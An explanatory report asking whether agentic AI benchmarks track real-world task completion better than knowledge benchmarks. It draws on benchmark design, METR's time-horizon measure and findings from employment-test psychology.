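# Do agentic benchmarks track real-world task completion better than knowledge benchmarks?

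## Knowledge tests, agentic tests and the claim about them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Developers and outside evaluators run the same benchmark on many models and publish the results as percentages or rankings. Much of the public discussion of AI progress relies on these results. A model here is a program trained on very large amounts of data that produces text in response to text. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

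A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the model answers each one in a single response. An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which the model takes many steps with tools, inside an environment such as a code repository or a shop's order system, and is scored on the result. Evaluators have lately given agentic benchmarks more weight, partly because they think these tests better show whether AI can complete real work.

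### From answer key to database check

The best-known knowledge benchmark is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020). It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences, hard sciences and other areas, which students collected by hand from free online sources. Some subjects come at several levels. For example, the high-school psychology questions resemble those of American Advanced Placement exams, while the professional ones come from practice material for a psychologists' exam.

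An invented question in the same style would be, "A ball is thrown straight up. Ignoring air resistance, what is its acceleration at the top of its flight?" The options are (A) zero, (B) 9.8 m/s² downwards, (C) 9.8 m/s² upwards and (D) a value that depends on the ball's mass. The answer key lists B. The grader is whatever decides whether a task was done correctly, and here a few lines of code are enough. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, instructs the model to end a multiple-choice answer with a line giving its letter. A program then extracts the last letter that fits the pattern, so a model that corrects itself midway gets credit for the correction. The reasoning gets no credit, and guessing at random among four options scores 25 per cent on average.

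GPQA uses the same four-option format for much harder, graduate-level science questions. The G and P stand for "Google-proof", because the questions are meant to be ones that a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a strictly vetted subset.

In SWE-bench, a model repairs software instead of answering a question. Jimenez and colleagues (2023) drew its 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Many published scores use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and suitable tests.

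*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how a task works. The model receives the project's repository (its full collection of code files) as it stood before the repair, along with the issue, which is the title and text of the fault report. It must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the human programmer's patch or the tests that will grade its own. The patch must pass the tests that failed because of the fault, as well as tests that already passed, which check that the repair hasn't broken something else. In one example, from the symbolic mathematics library sympy, the human repair touched five lines, and the annotators judged that an engineer who knew the code would need less than fifteen minutes. The issue included a suggested solution close to the one the maintainers merged.

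That example is fairly easy, but not unusually so. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90 per cent of the tasks in under an hour, and 87 per cent of the tasks are bug fixes. A patch can pass the tests and still introduce faults that they do not cover.

A model by itself only produces text, so it needs software to supply tools, manage its memory and turn its output into actions. This software is called a scaffold, or harness, and the model and scaffold together make up an agent. SWE-Agent, a scaffold common in this work, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks each change for errors and a tool for searching a directory. The model issues a search or edit command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its patch. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the agent, and Brand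 and Denain argue that it reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests how an agent interacts with tools and a user in customer service. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training such agents, describes the benchmark's two domains, an online shop and an airline, each with its own database and tools. In an invented but typical task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a quieter one, or return it if the shop has none. A second language model plays the customer from a brief that the agent cannot see, and reveals the details only as the conversation proceeds. The agent must follow a written policy that tells it to check who the customer is, exchange only items that have arrived, and get an explicit yes before changing an order. It looks up the order, checks the stock, proposes the exchange and, after the customer agrees, records it. The grader then compares the database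 with the state that correct handling would have produced, and gives a score of zero if the order lists the wrong keyboard, however courteous the agent was.

The successor, τ²-Bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, as when a support agent talks someone through their phone's settings. In the version Artificial Analysis ran, success depended on outcomes such as whether the customer's mobile data worked at the end. *T1-Bench* (2026) has a similar design, with a simulated customer, domain-specific policies and tools for searching, booking and cancelling.

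Both kinds of test take tasks from public sources, so both are vulnerable to contamination, which is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Contamination can make a test measure memory instead of ability. MMLU's questions came from the open web, where model developers also gather training text. SWE-bench's repositories are also public, and half of the issues in the Verified subset date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that current models have trained on the code, and probably on the issues too.

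### Cases near the line

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks. They counted a test as agentic if the system operates in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a desktop, and follows an observation-action loop, in which it acts, sees what happened and chooses its next action accordingly.

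By that rule, a single function call is not an agentic task. Suppose a model receives a list of functions and a request for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, and must write the one correct call. The grader compares the call with a reference without running it, so the model gets no result back. This is a question with a known answer, even though the answer is code. The task becomes agentic when the scaffold executes the call, returns an error and leaves the model to recover.

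GPQA with web search is harder to classify. The model searches, reads and searches again, which satisfies the rule, but the question and answer key are the same and the grader still checks only one letter. It seems best to call such a run a knowledge benchmark with an agentic procedure, and to keep its scores separate from those of models without search. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) now lets models run Python code when answering CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems with checkable answers.

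A long competition mathematics problem counts as a knowledge test because the model gives a single response. Solving it can take pages of reasoning, but no environment responds to the model along the way, and the grader checks only the final number. "Knowledge" is a poor name for what these problems require, and many writers call such tests reasoning benchmarks instead.

Whether a test is agentic depends partly on how someone runs it, and evaluators do not always classify tests the same way. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, appears in Wang and colleagues' list, but Artificial Analysis prompted the model for one block of Python at each step and gave it no tools.

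### How the question sets wore out

Early scores on MMLU and SWE-bench were low and have since been surpassed. *UL2* (2022) reports an MMLU score of 39.2 per cent for its 20-billion-parameter language model and 27.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, for a version of the older T5. Scores on SWE-bench were even lower in 2023, when the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent of the issues.

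A test is saturated when top models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA has reached this point. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because of saturation, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already treated the test as a symbol of the problem in May. The problem is not limited to GPQA. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that its makers designed to be hard for AI.

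Models still get many questions wrong on some question sets. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In the October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 per cent on the reasoning half, but only 58 and 50 per cent on the knowledge half. Recalling obscure facts is still harder for models than much of the reasoning that once seemed harder to test.

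Epoch AI attributes classic reasoning benchmarks' loss of usefulness to the features they shared. They used only text, had answers that were easy to grade, and set problems that human experts could solve within hours and better than any model. Models have caught up on tests of this kind, so a new test has to drop at least one of those features. It could include pictures. In the essay's example, top models given a flat-pack furniture manual identified the step at which each part was first used only about 40 per cent of the time. A test could also set much longer tasks, or require work that people have to judge, as official judges did with AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Or it could use problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

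Only the longer tasks and the work that people must judge lead directly to agentic benchmarks, since a picture puzzle or an open mathematical problem can still be a question with one answer. The saturation of MMLU and GPQA is therefore a reason to replace them, but not necessarily with agentic benchmarks. Epoch AI also sees a use for reasoning tests alongside practical ones, because they can help show whether an agent failed a real task because it couldn't reason through the problem.

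### An index that changed its contents

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes it as an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Its makers have revised it repeatedly, and their published version history shows what they came to think was worth measuring. The table lists the main changes of 2026.

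| Version | Date | Left the index | Entered the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
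| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond |

The January revision removed three tests in the older style: MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (short programming puzzles). It added GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and similar files like those professionals deliver. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50, which restored some room for scores to rise. VentureBeat quoted a researcher, Aravind Sundar, who put the claim in its popular form when he described the revision as part of a wider move to measuring intelligence "less by recall and more by economically useful action".

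Artificial Analysis (2026) went further with version 4.1, which it presented as "a shift toward agentic workloads". Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out office workflows across simulated business applications, and a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Version 5 added FrontierCode 2.0, which grades an agent's change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it.

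The published weights have changed less consistently than the announcements suggest. Agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, made up 50 per cent of version 4.1, 40 per cent of versions 4.2 and 4.3, and 60 per cent of version 5 (counting CritPt as a question set, despite its new tools). Over the same months, the weight of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also penalises invented answers, rose from 12 to 15 per cent. Together with HLE-Diamond, it still accounts for a quarter of the index. Some agentic tests have also been added and then removed, including τ³-Banking, which lasted about three months.

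The company says it made the revisions to bring tasks closer to real use, to separate the leading models and to stop developers from gaming the tests. To make gaming harder, 60 per cent of version 5 uses private questions or held-out answers. A new, private set of questions could meet the last two aims without agentic tasks. The revisions are therefore good evidence of what one influential evaluator values, but much weaker evidence that agentic scores predict performance on real work.

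A testable version of that forecast is that differences between models' scores on agentic benchmarks more accurately predict differences in the real work those models complete than differences between their scores on knowledge benchmarks do.

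## Four things that "tracking real work" can mean

A benchmark score can track real work in four senses. The simplest is level, which means that a model that scores 60 per cent also completes 60 per cent of the corresponding real tasks. A weaker sense is rank, which only requires that the higher-scoring of two models also does better at real work. Claims about AI progress usually concern gain, meaning that a rise in the score brings a proportionate rise in the work done. A company deciding whether to adopt a model may only need a threshold, a score above which models are good enough for its purpose.

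Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 per cent on a benchmark, and an insurer then gives each the same large batch of real claims to process. They complete 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the batch. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, and its gains consistently predict gains in real work, with each extra point of score adding half a point to the share of claims completed. But the levels are wrong, so anyone who took the scores at face value would expect twice as much finished work as the insurer gets.

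The threshold depends on what the insurer needs. If bad attempts are easy to spot and redo, 30 per cent may be enough, and a model that scores 60 is then ready. If the insurer needs nine claims in ten done correctly, no score on this benchmark is high enough, because on the same line a perfect score corresponds to only 50 per cent of the real work.

If benchmark scores exactly matched the percentage of real work completed, the benchmark would also track work in the other three senses, but a near match might not. If three models score 79, 80 and 81 and complete 81, 80 and 79 per cent of the work, every score is within two points of the true level, yet the ranking is reversed. A perfect ranking guarantees even less. If the insurer's models had completed 20, 21 and 60 per cent of the work, the benchmark would still have ranked them correctly, but the first 20 points of improvement on it would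 have added only one percentage point of completed work.

Researchers mostly report a correlation, a number between -1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while Spearman's ρ compares only the two rankings. Both equal 1 for the insurer's three models, so neither shows that the levels are off by half.

Two sets of tasks can rank agents similarly even when the agents' scores differ between them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams entered agents to work on industrial maintenance problems. The organisers ranked entries on a public set of tasks and again on a hidden one. In the planning track, the two rankings of 20 teams agreed fairly well (ρ = 0.69), but scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden set on average. In the execution track, ρ was -0.13, but with only 13 entries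 its 95 per cent interval runs from about -0.64 to 0.45, so the result is compatible with moderate agreement as well as with none. The hidden tasks were still benchmark tasks, and real work probably differs more from the public tasks than they did.

### Choosing the outcome

Each of these senses compares test scores with a criterion, meaning the real outcome the test should predict. For AI, the criterion could be at least four things: the work a model completes alone, the work a person completes with its help, the work a client or colleague accepts, or the economic value of the result.

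These can favour different models. Suppose a firm uses AI models to write financial reports. Working alone, model A gets 50 reports in 100 right and model B gets 40. A's mistakes look like the rest of the report, so an accountant has to check every line, whereas B flags the figures that need checking. The accountant may well finish more correct reports per week with B. Clients might accept 70 of A's reports, including 20 with errors that nobody noticed. If one report supports a large loan and the other 99 go unread, most of the economic value depends on that one report.

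Personnel selection, the branch of psychology that tests job applicants, has long faced this problem. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from 1926, advised that the choice of criterion depends on its intended use and on what dependable records exist. Bechtoldt (1951) added that the outcome at one stage can be used to predict the outcome at the next, with the final measure of success as the "ultimate" criterion. In software, passing the tests might predict whether a maintainer merges a patch, and the merge might predict whether the code is still in use a year later. A study that stops at the merge measures a real outcome, but it may not be the one the software's buyer cares about.

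The choice can change the results a great deal. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, used older data and found that tests of general mental ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on performance tests, in which workers carry out parts of the job, but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, found that one battery of aptitude tests predicted all five outcomes they examined, some better than others.

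Salgado and Moscoso suggest that mental ability may predict a worker's maximum performance better than typical performance, although Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only the maximum. Similarly, if developers in an AI evaluation tune an agent's scaffold for the task and keep the best of several attempts, the result is close to the agent's maximum performance, which an ordinary user may never see.

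### Predicting an outcome and measuring an ability

Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast the criterion. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, which it defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. This report treats them separately because a test can have either without the other.

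A quiz on the capitals of small countries might predict coding success across a mixed group of models because larger models do better at both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern in OpenLLM Leaderboard results. When he applied the statistical methods psychologists use to infer human abilities, the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a stand-in for model size. This kind of prediction works only while the same cause drives both scores. Training a small model on geography, for example, would raise its quiz score without improving its code.

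Conversely, a test may measure mathematical reasoning well and still be a poor guide to performance in bookkeeping, where most failures come from missing receipts and misread instructions. Sometimes the problem is the choice of questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. Success on those problems would not predict success with larger numbers.

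Benchmark makers have not paid much attention to either kind of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. About 31 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many of the agentic benchmarks now in use came out too late for the review, so its figures are better evidence of the field's habits than of the quality of current tests.

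### How noise hides a relationship

Even a test with a strong link to real work can appear to have a weak one if either measurement is noisy. Measurement reliability is how far a score or ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation with other tasks, runs or scaffolds. Statisticians express it as a number from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect repeatability). Noise then shrinks, or attenuates, the correlation by a known amount:

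observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

With a true correlation of 0.8, a test reliability of 0.9 and a criterion reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59.

This matters most when two tests differ in reliability. Suppose a knowledge test and an agentic test both have a true correlation of 0.8 with the same criterion, whose reliability is 0.6. If the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.95 and the agentic test has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlations are about 0.60 and 0.48. The knowledge test looks like the better predictor only because its scores are more reliable. Agentic tests can have this problem because their scores can change with the scaffold and from run to run.

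Personnel psychologists usually correct for noise in the criterion but not in the test, since an employer has to use the test as it is. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. It assumes a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings, which raises the correlation by 29 per cent. Other researchers prefer 0.52, which raises it by 39 per cent. A company choosing a model from a leaderboard is in the employer's position and should also leave the test's noise in. A researcher who asks whether the underlying abilities are related would correct for noise in both the test and the criterion.

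More observations of real work reduce the noise. Salgado and Moscoso cite research in which the output records of workers without piece-rate pay had a reliability of 0.55 over one week, 0.83 over four weeks and 0.97 over thirty weeks. A trial in which each model attempts a dozen real jobs may therefore understate how well either kind of benchmark predicts real performance.

### Narrow samples and shared trends

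Range restriction can also make a useful test look useless. It occurs when the people or models in a study differ less from one another than those the test will be used on. If a company hires only the top scorers on an aptitude test and later compares their scores with their job performance, it will find a weaker relationship than it would have found among all its applicants.

The effect can be large. Let *r* be the correlation in the full group, and let *u* be the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. If the narrow group is selected by score alone, its correlation is *ru* / √(1 - *r*² + *r*²*u*²). Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across several years of models, and the leading models have 40 per cent of the full spread. Among those leading models, the correlation is only about 0.47, even though the test and the work are the same. Studies of frontier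 models alone will therefore tend to find weak correlations. A fair comparison of knowledge and agentic tests has to use the same models for both.

Time has the opposite effect and can make a poor predictor look excellent. Models have improved year by year on most tests, and people have also used them for more work. Any two series that rise together will correlate, whether or not one says anything about the other. Consider four successive invented releases:

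| Release | Benchmark score | Score expected from trend | Real tasks completed (%) | Tasks expected from trend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 38 | 40 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 48 | 50 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 62 | 60 | 38 | 40 |

The correlation between benchmark scores and performance at real work is 0.94, and the rank correlation is 1. But each release that is above its trend over time on the benchmark is below its trend at work, and vice versa. Once the trend is removed, the correlation is -1, so of two models of the same age, the one with the lower score would be the better choice for work.

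The trend is still useful to a forecaster who only wants to know whether next year's models will do more than this year's. But it gives both kinds of benchmark a high correlation with real work, so it cannot show which kind is better. A researcher can find out by comparing models released at about the same time, or by checking whether models that score unusually well for their release date are also unusually good at real work. Both methods narrow the range of scores, which weakens the correlation again, so they need more models or more precise measurements.

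### What employment tests found

Psychologists have long debated whether a test should resemble the job. In 1968, Wernimont and Campbell distinguished signs from samples. A sign measures a trait, such as intelligence, that in theory relates to good performance. A sample is a piece of behaviour that represents the job itself, such as welding in a test for welders. *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* recounts their argument that samples predict better. Later writers held that the best predictors correspond to the job point by point. On this view, agentic benchmarks should predict real work better than knowledge benchmarks, because repairing a repository is closer to a programmer's work than answering a question about programming.

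In 1998 the evidence seemed to agree, as a much-cited summary by Schmidt and Hunter put work sample tests at the top, with a validity of 0.54. Validity here is the correlation between test scores and job performance, corrected for noise in the performance measure and for range restriction. A validity of 0.40, for example, means that an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average will tend to perform 0.4 standard deviations above average at work. These figures therefore cover rank and gain, but not level or threshold.

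The 2022 reanalysis by Sackett and colleagues changed the order:

| Type of test | Validity, 1998 | Observed correlation, 2022 | Validity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge (job-specific) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 |

Part of the change came from newer data and part from a flaw in the older corrections. Most studies test people who already have the job. Their employer usually hired them for reasons other than their test scores, so the range of those scores is only slightly restricted. Earlier researchers often applied corrections derived from studies of applicants, where the restriction can be severe, and so overestimated validity. The 2022 figures for work samples and job knowledge include no correction for range restriction.

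On these estimates, knowledge tests came out somewhat ahead of work samples. The lead is not secure, because the two figures come from different studies of different workers, and validity varied considerably between settings. *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) has since estimated the validity of job-specific knowledge tests at 0.36, which nearly closes the gap. Cucina and Hayes also object that supervisors' ratings, the usual criterion in this research, may not reflect what employees know.

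How relevant the knowledge is to the job seems to matter more than the lead itself. The table's 0.31 covers 59 studies of tests written for the job in question. Across all 164 studies, including cases such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers, the observed correlation was only 0.22, lower than for work samples. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.36 for job-specific tests to 0.21 for tests about an occupation in general. Tests used for professional certification also had a validity of 0.21. MMLU's professional psychology questions are more like certification tests than a test written for one job.

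Sackett and colleagues drew a similar lesson in a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). It lists both job knowledge tests and work samples among the job-specific measures that did well, and takes their success as support for samples over signs. A test can evidently sample the knowledge a job requires without having people do the job. The division between signs and samples therefore does not exactly match the one between knowledge and agentic benchmarks.

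### From applicants to models

The formulas for noise and range restriction depend only on how scores vary, so they apply to models as well as to people. The validity figures measured on people do not apply to models. Nearly everyone who applies for a mechanic's job can remember the morning's instructions, use a screwdriver and notice that an engine has not started, so a knowledge test can leave these abilities out. Models can differ a good deal in how well they use tools or recover from an error twenty steps into a task, so an agentic benchmark may add more information about models than a work sample adds about people.

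People and models also acquire knowledge differently. People often learn the facts of a job while learning to do it, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that job knowledge fully accounted for the link between mental ability and job performance. A model can learn the same facts from text without having practised the work, and may even have seen the test during training. This would make knowledge scores weaker predictors of performance, although contamination affects public agentic tasks too.

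The studies behind the personnel figures also cover thousands of people, whereas a comparison of AI systems may include a dozen models, several of them versions of one another. A correlation based on so few, closely related models is very uncertain.

One practical advantage of studying models is that a researcher can give every model both kinds of test and then the same real tasks. Most employment studies of knowledge tests and work samples did not do this with their workers. Such an experiment should vary the subject of the tests as well as their format. If a test's relevance to the task matters as much for models as for people, questions about tax law could predict success at preparing tax returns better than an agentic test of repairing Python code.

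## The argument that tests closer to long work are better measures

The usual case for agentic benchmarks starts from what real work is like. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, write that tests such as MMLU mostly measure "static knowledge rather than the dynamic problem-solving capabilities essential for real-world applications". Most of them work at METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Becker (2025), one of the co-authors, points out in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that a GPQA score of 50 per cent places a model about halfway between guessing and an expert, but doesn't usefully describe what the model can do.

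Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Real work is a long chain of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones.
2. Finishing such a chain takes abilities that a single answer does not call on, such as keeping track of what has happened, using tools and recovering from errors.
3. Agentic benchmarks call on those abilities.
4. So gains on agentic benchmarks reflect gains at work more faithfully than gains on knowledge benchmarks do.

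Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, just as a good test of mathematical reasoning can be a poor predictor of bookkeeping skill.

### Small errors over a hundred steps

METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, does not count work as a long task if it splits easily into separate pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

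Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened before. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes the job with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. The table compares this with a test of 500 separate questions, each as hard as one step.

| Success per step | Expected wrong answers in 500 questions | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
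|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 25 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 2.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 90% |

A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes the model from failing most jobs to finishing nine in ten. The same rise adds less than one percentage point on the question test, which is easy to miss. Chance typically moves a score of 99 per cent on 500 questions by about 0.4 points either way. If the answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred, a flawless model scores only 99 per cent.

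At the top of the table, however, the success rate per step rises from 90 to 95 per cent while the model still finishes almost no 100-step jobs. The number of wrong answers on the question test halves over the same range. A benchmark of only long tasks would miss this improvement, so an evaluator who wants to track progress from the beginning needs short tasks too.

Some hard problems do not fit the chain at all. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same formula to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, but only as a simple starting point. According to the paper, real reasoning is more structured than a chain that breaks at random, and solving these puzzles often depends more on finding one correct simplification than on completing a long, error-free derivation. Similarly, a tax adviser may have to spot the one rule that decides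 a case.

A more serious objection is that people seldom give a model the whole chain of steps. Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task (*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). If someone checks the result after every tenth step, a model with 99 per cent success per step completes each ten-step chain about 90 per cent of the time. For that kind of use, a good set of questions on the right subject might be informative enough.

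Becker's talk contains a partial reply. Suppose a person can do both task A and task B, while a model can do A faster but cannot do B. If B depends on the details of how the model did A, the person has to reconstruct those details before starting B, and may be better off doing both tasks. Splitting a chain of tasks therefore creates extra work, but a benchmark that scores A by itself will still count the model's work as a success.

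### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the 100-step calculation, a single mistake fails the whole job, but in practice an agent can often run its code, read the error message and try again. If it makes a mistake at a step with probability *e* and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 1 - *e*(1 - *r*). A model with an error rate of 1 per cent per step then finishes 61 per cent of 100-step jobs if it repairs half its errors, and 90 per cent if it repairs nine in ten. To match those results without repairing any errors, a model would have to make half or a tenth as many. Recovery can therefore matter as much as accuracy, though the formula leaves out the time that repairs take. A model answering a single question can also correct itself as it reasons, but it gets no error message to help it.

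Kwa and colleagues found signs of this when they read the records of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only 2. In one debugging task, another version of GPT-4 put a misplaced backslash into a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made faulty edits on that task, but then changed course and rewrote the whole file.

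The same records show that factors other than recovery also mattered. Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's, about a fifth of each model's total, and a question test can detect such errors. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting work without checking it. The comparison between the models is rough, because o1 solved more of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

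A small trial on METR's own code separated knowledge from the other abilities more clearly. Kwa and colleagues gave three models real issues from an internal repository and asked outside contractors to attempt some of them. The contractors were often unfamiliar with the project's tools and techniques. The models had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of a working codebase. They failed all of about 30 attempts at one issue that required simple comments in 10 Python files, which took the maintainers less than five minutes. Those models date from 2024, and the trial covered only a handful of issues, but it shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail at an easy job.

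Abilities that differ in principle may still improve together. Epoch AI reports that scores on benchmarks in nominally different fields are highly correlated. It also reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely followed Epoch's general capability index until the METR measure saturated. A knowledge test could therefore predict agentic scores without testing agentic skills, just as a quiz on capital cities might predict coding scores.

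### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to score models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single actions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks lasting one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research engineering problems from RE-Bench. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest is to make a financial trading simulator run 30 times as fast.

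The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' relevant experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. They set each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, they had to rely on their own estimates.

Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, using a threshold based on human performance where the score was not already one or the other. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

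*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50 per cent for any *β*. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the formula predicts 80 per cent success on 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent on four-hour tasks.

On this scale, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Measuring ability by task length partly answers Becker's complaint about percentages, since "tasks that take a newcomer two hours" means more to most people than "halfway to an expert on GPQA".

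A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

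The time horizon is also not a purely agentic measure. Many of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions, and Kwa and colleagues say that tasks of under a minute measure knowledge relevant to software engineering. They added these tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not complete longer ones. The early part of METR's trend therefore depends heavily on something close to a small knowledge benchmark.

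### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) offered a simpler explanation of METR's data. A constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human could explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. This is the 100-step chain with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord took the good fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He left open whether other sets of tasks would follow the same rule.

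Ord's model can be checked against METR's own figures. If success is 2^(-*t*/*h*), it equals 80 per cent when *t* is about 0.32*h*, so an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be roughly a third of its 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, a ratio of about 0.17 to 0.25. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50 per cent horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes under Ord's model, but METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

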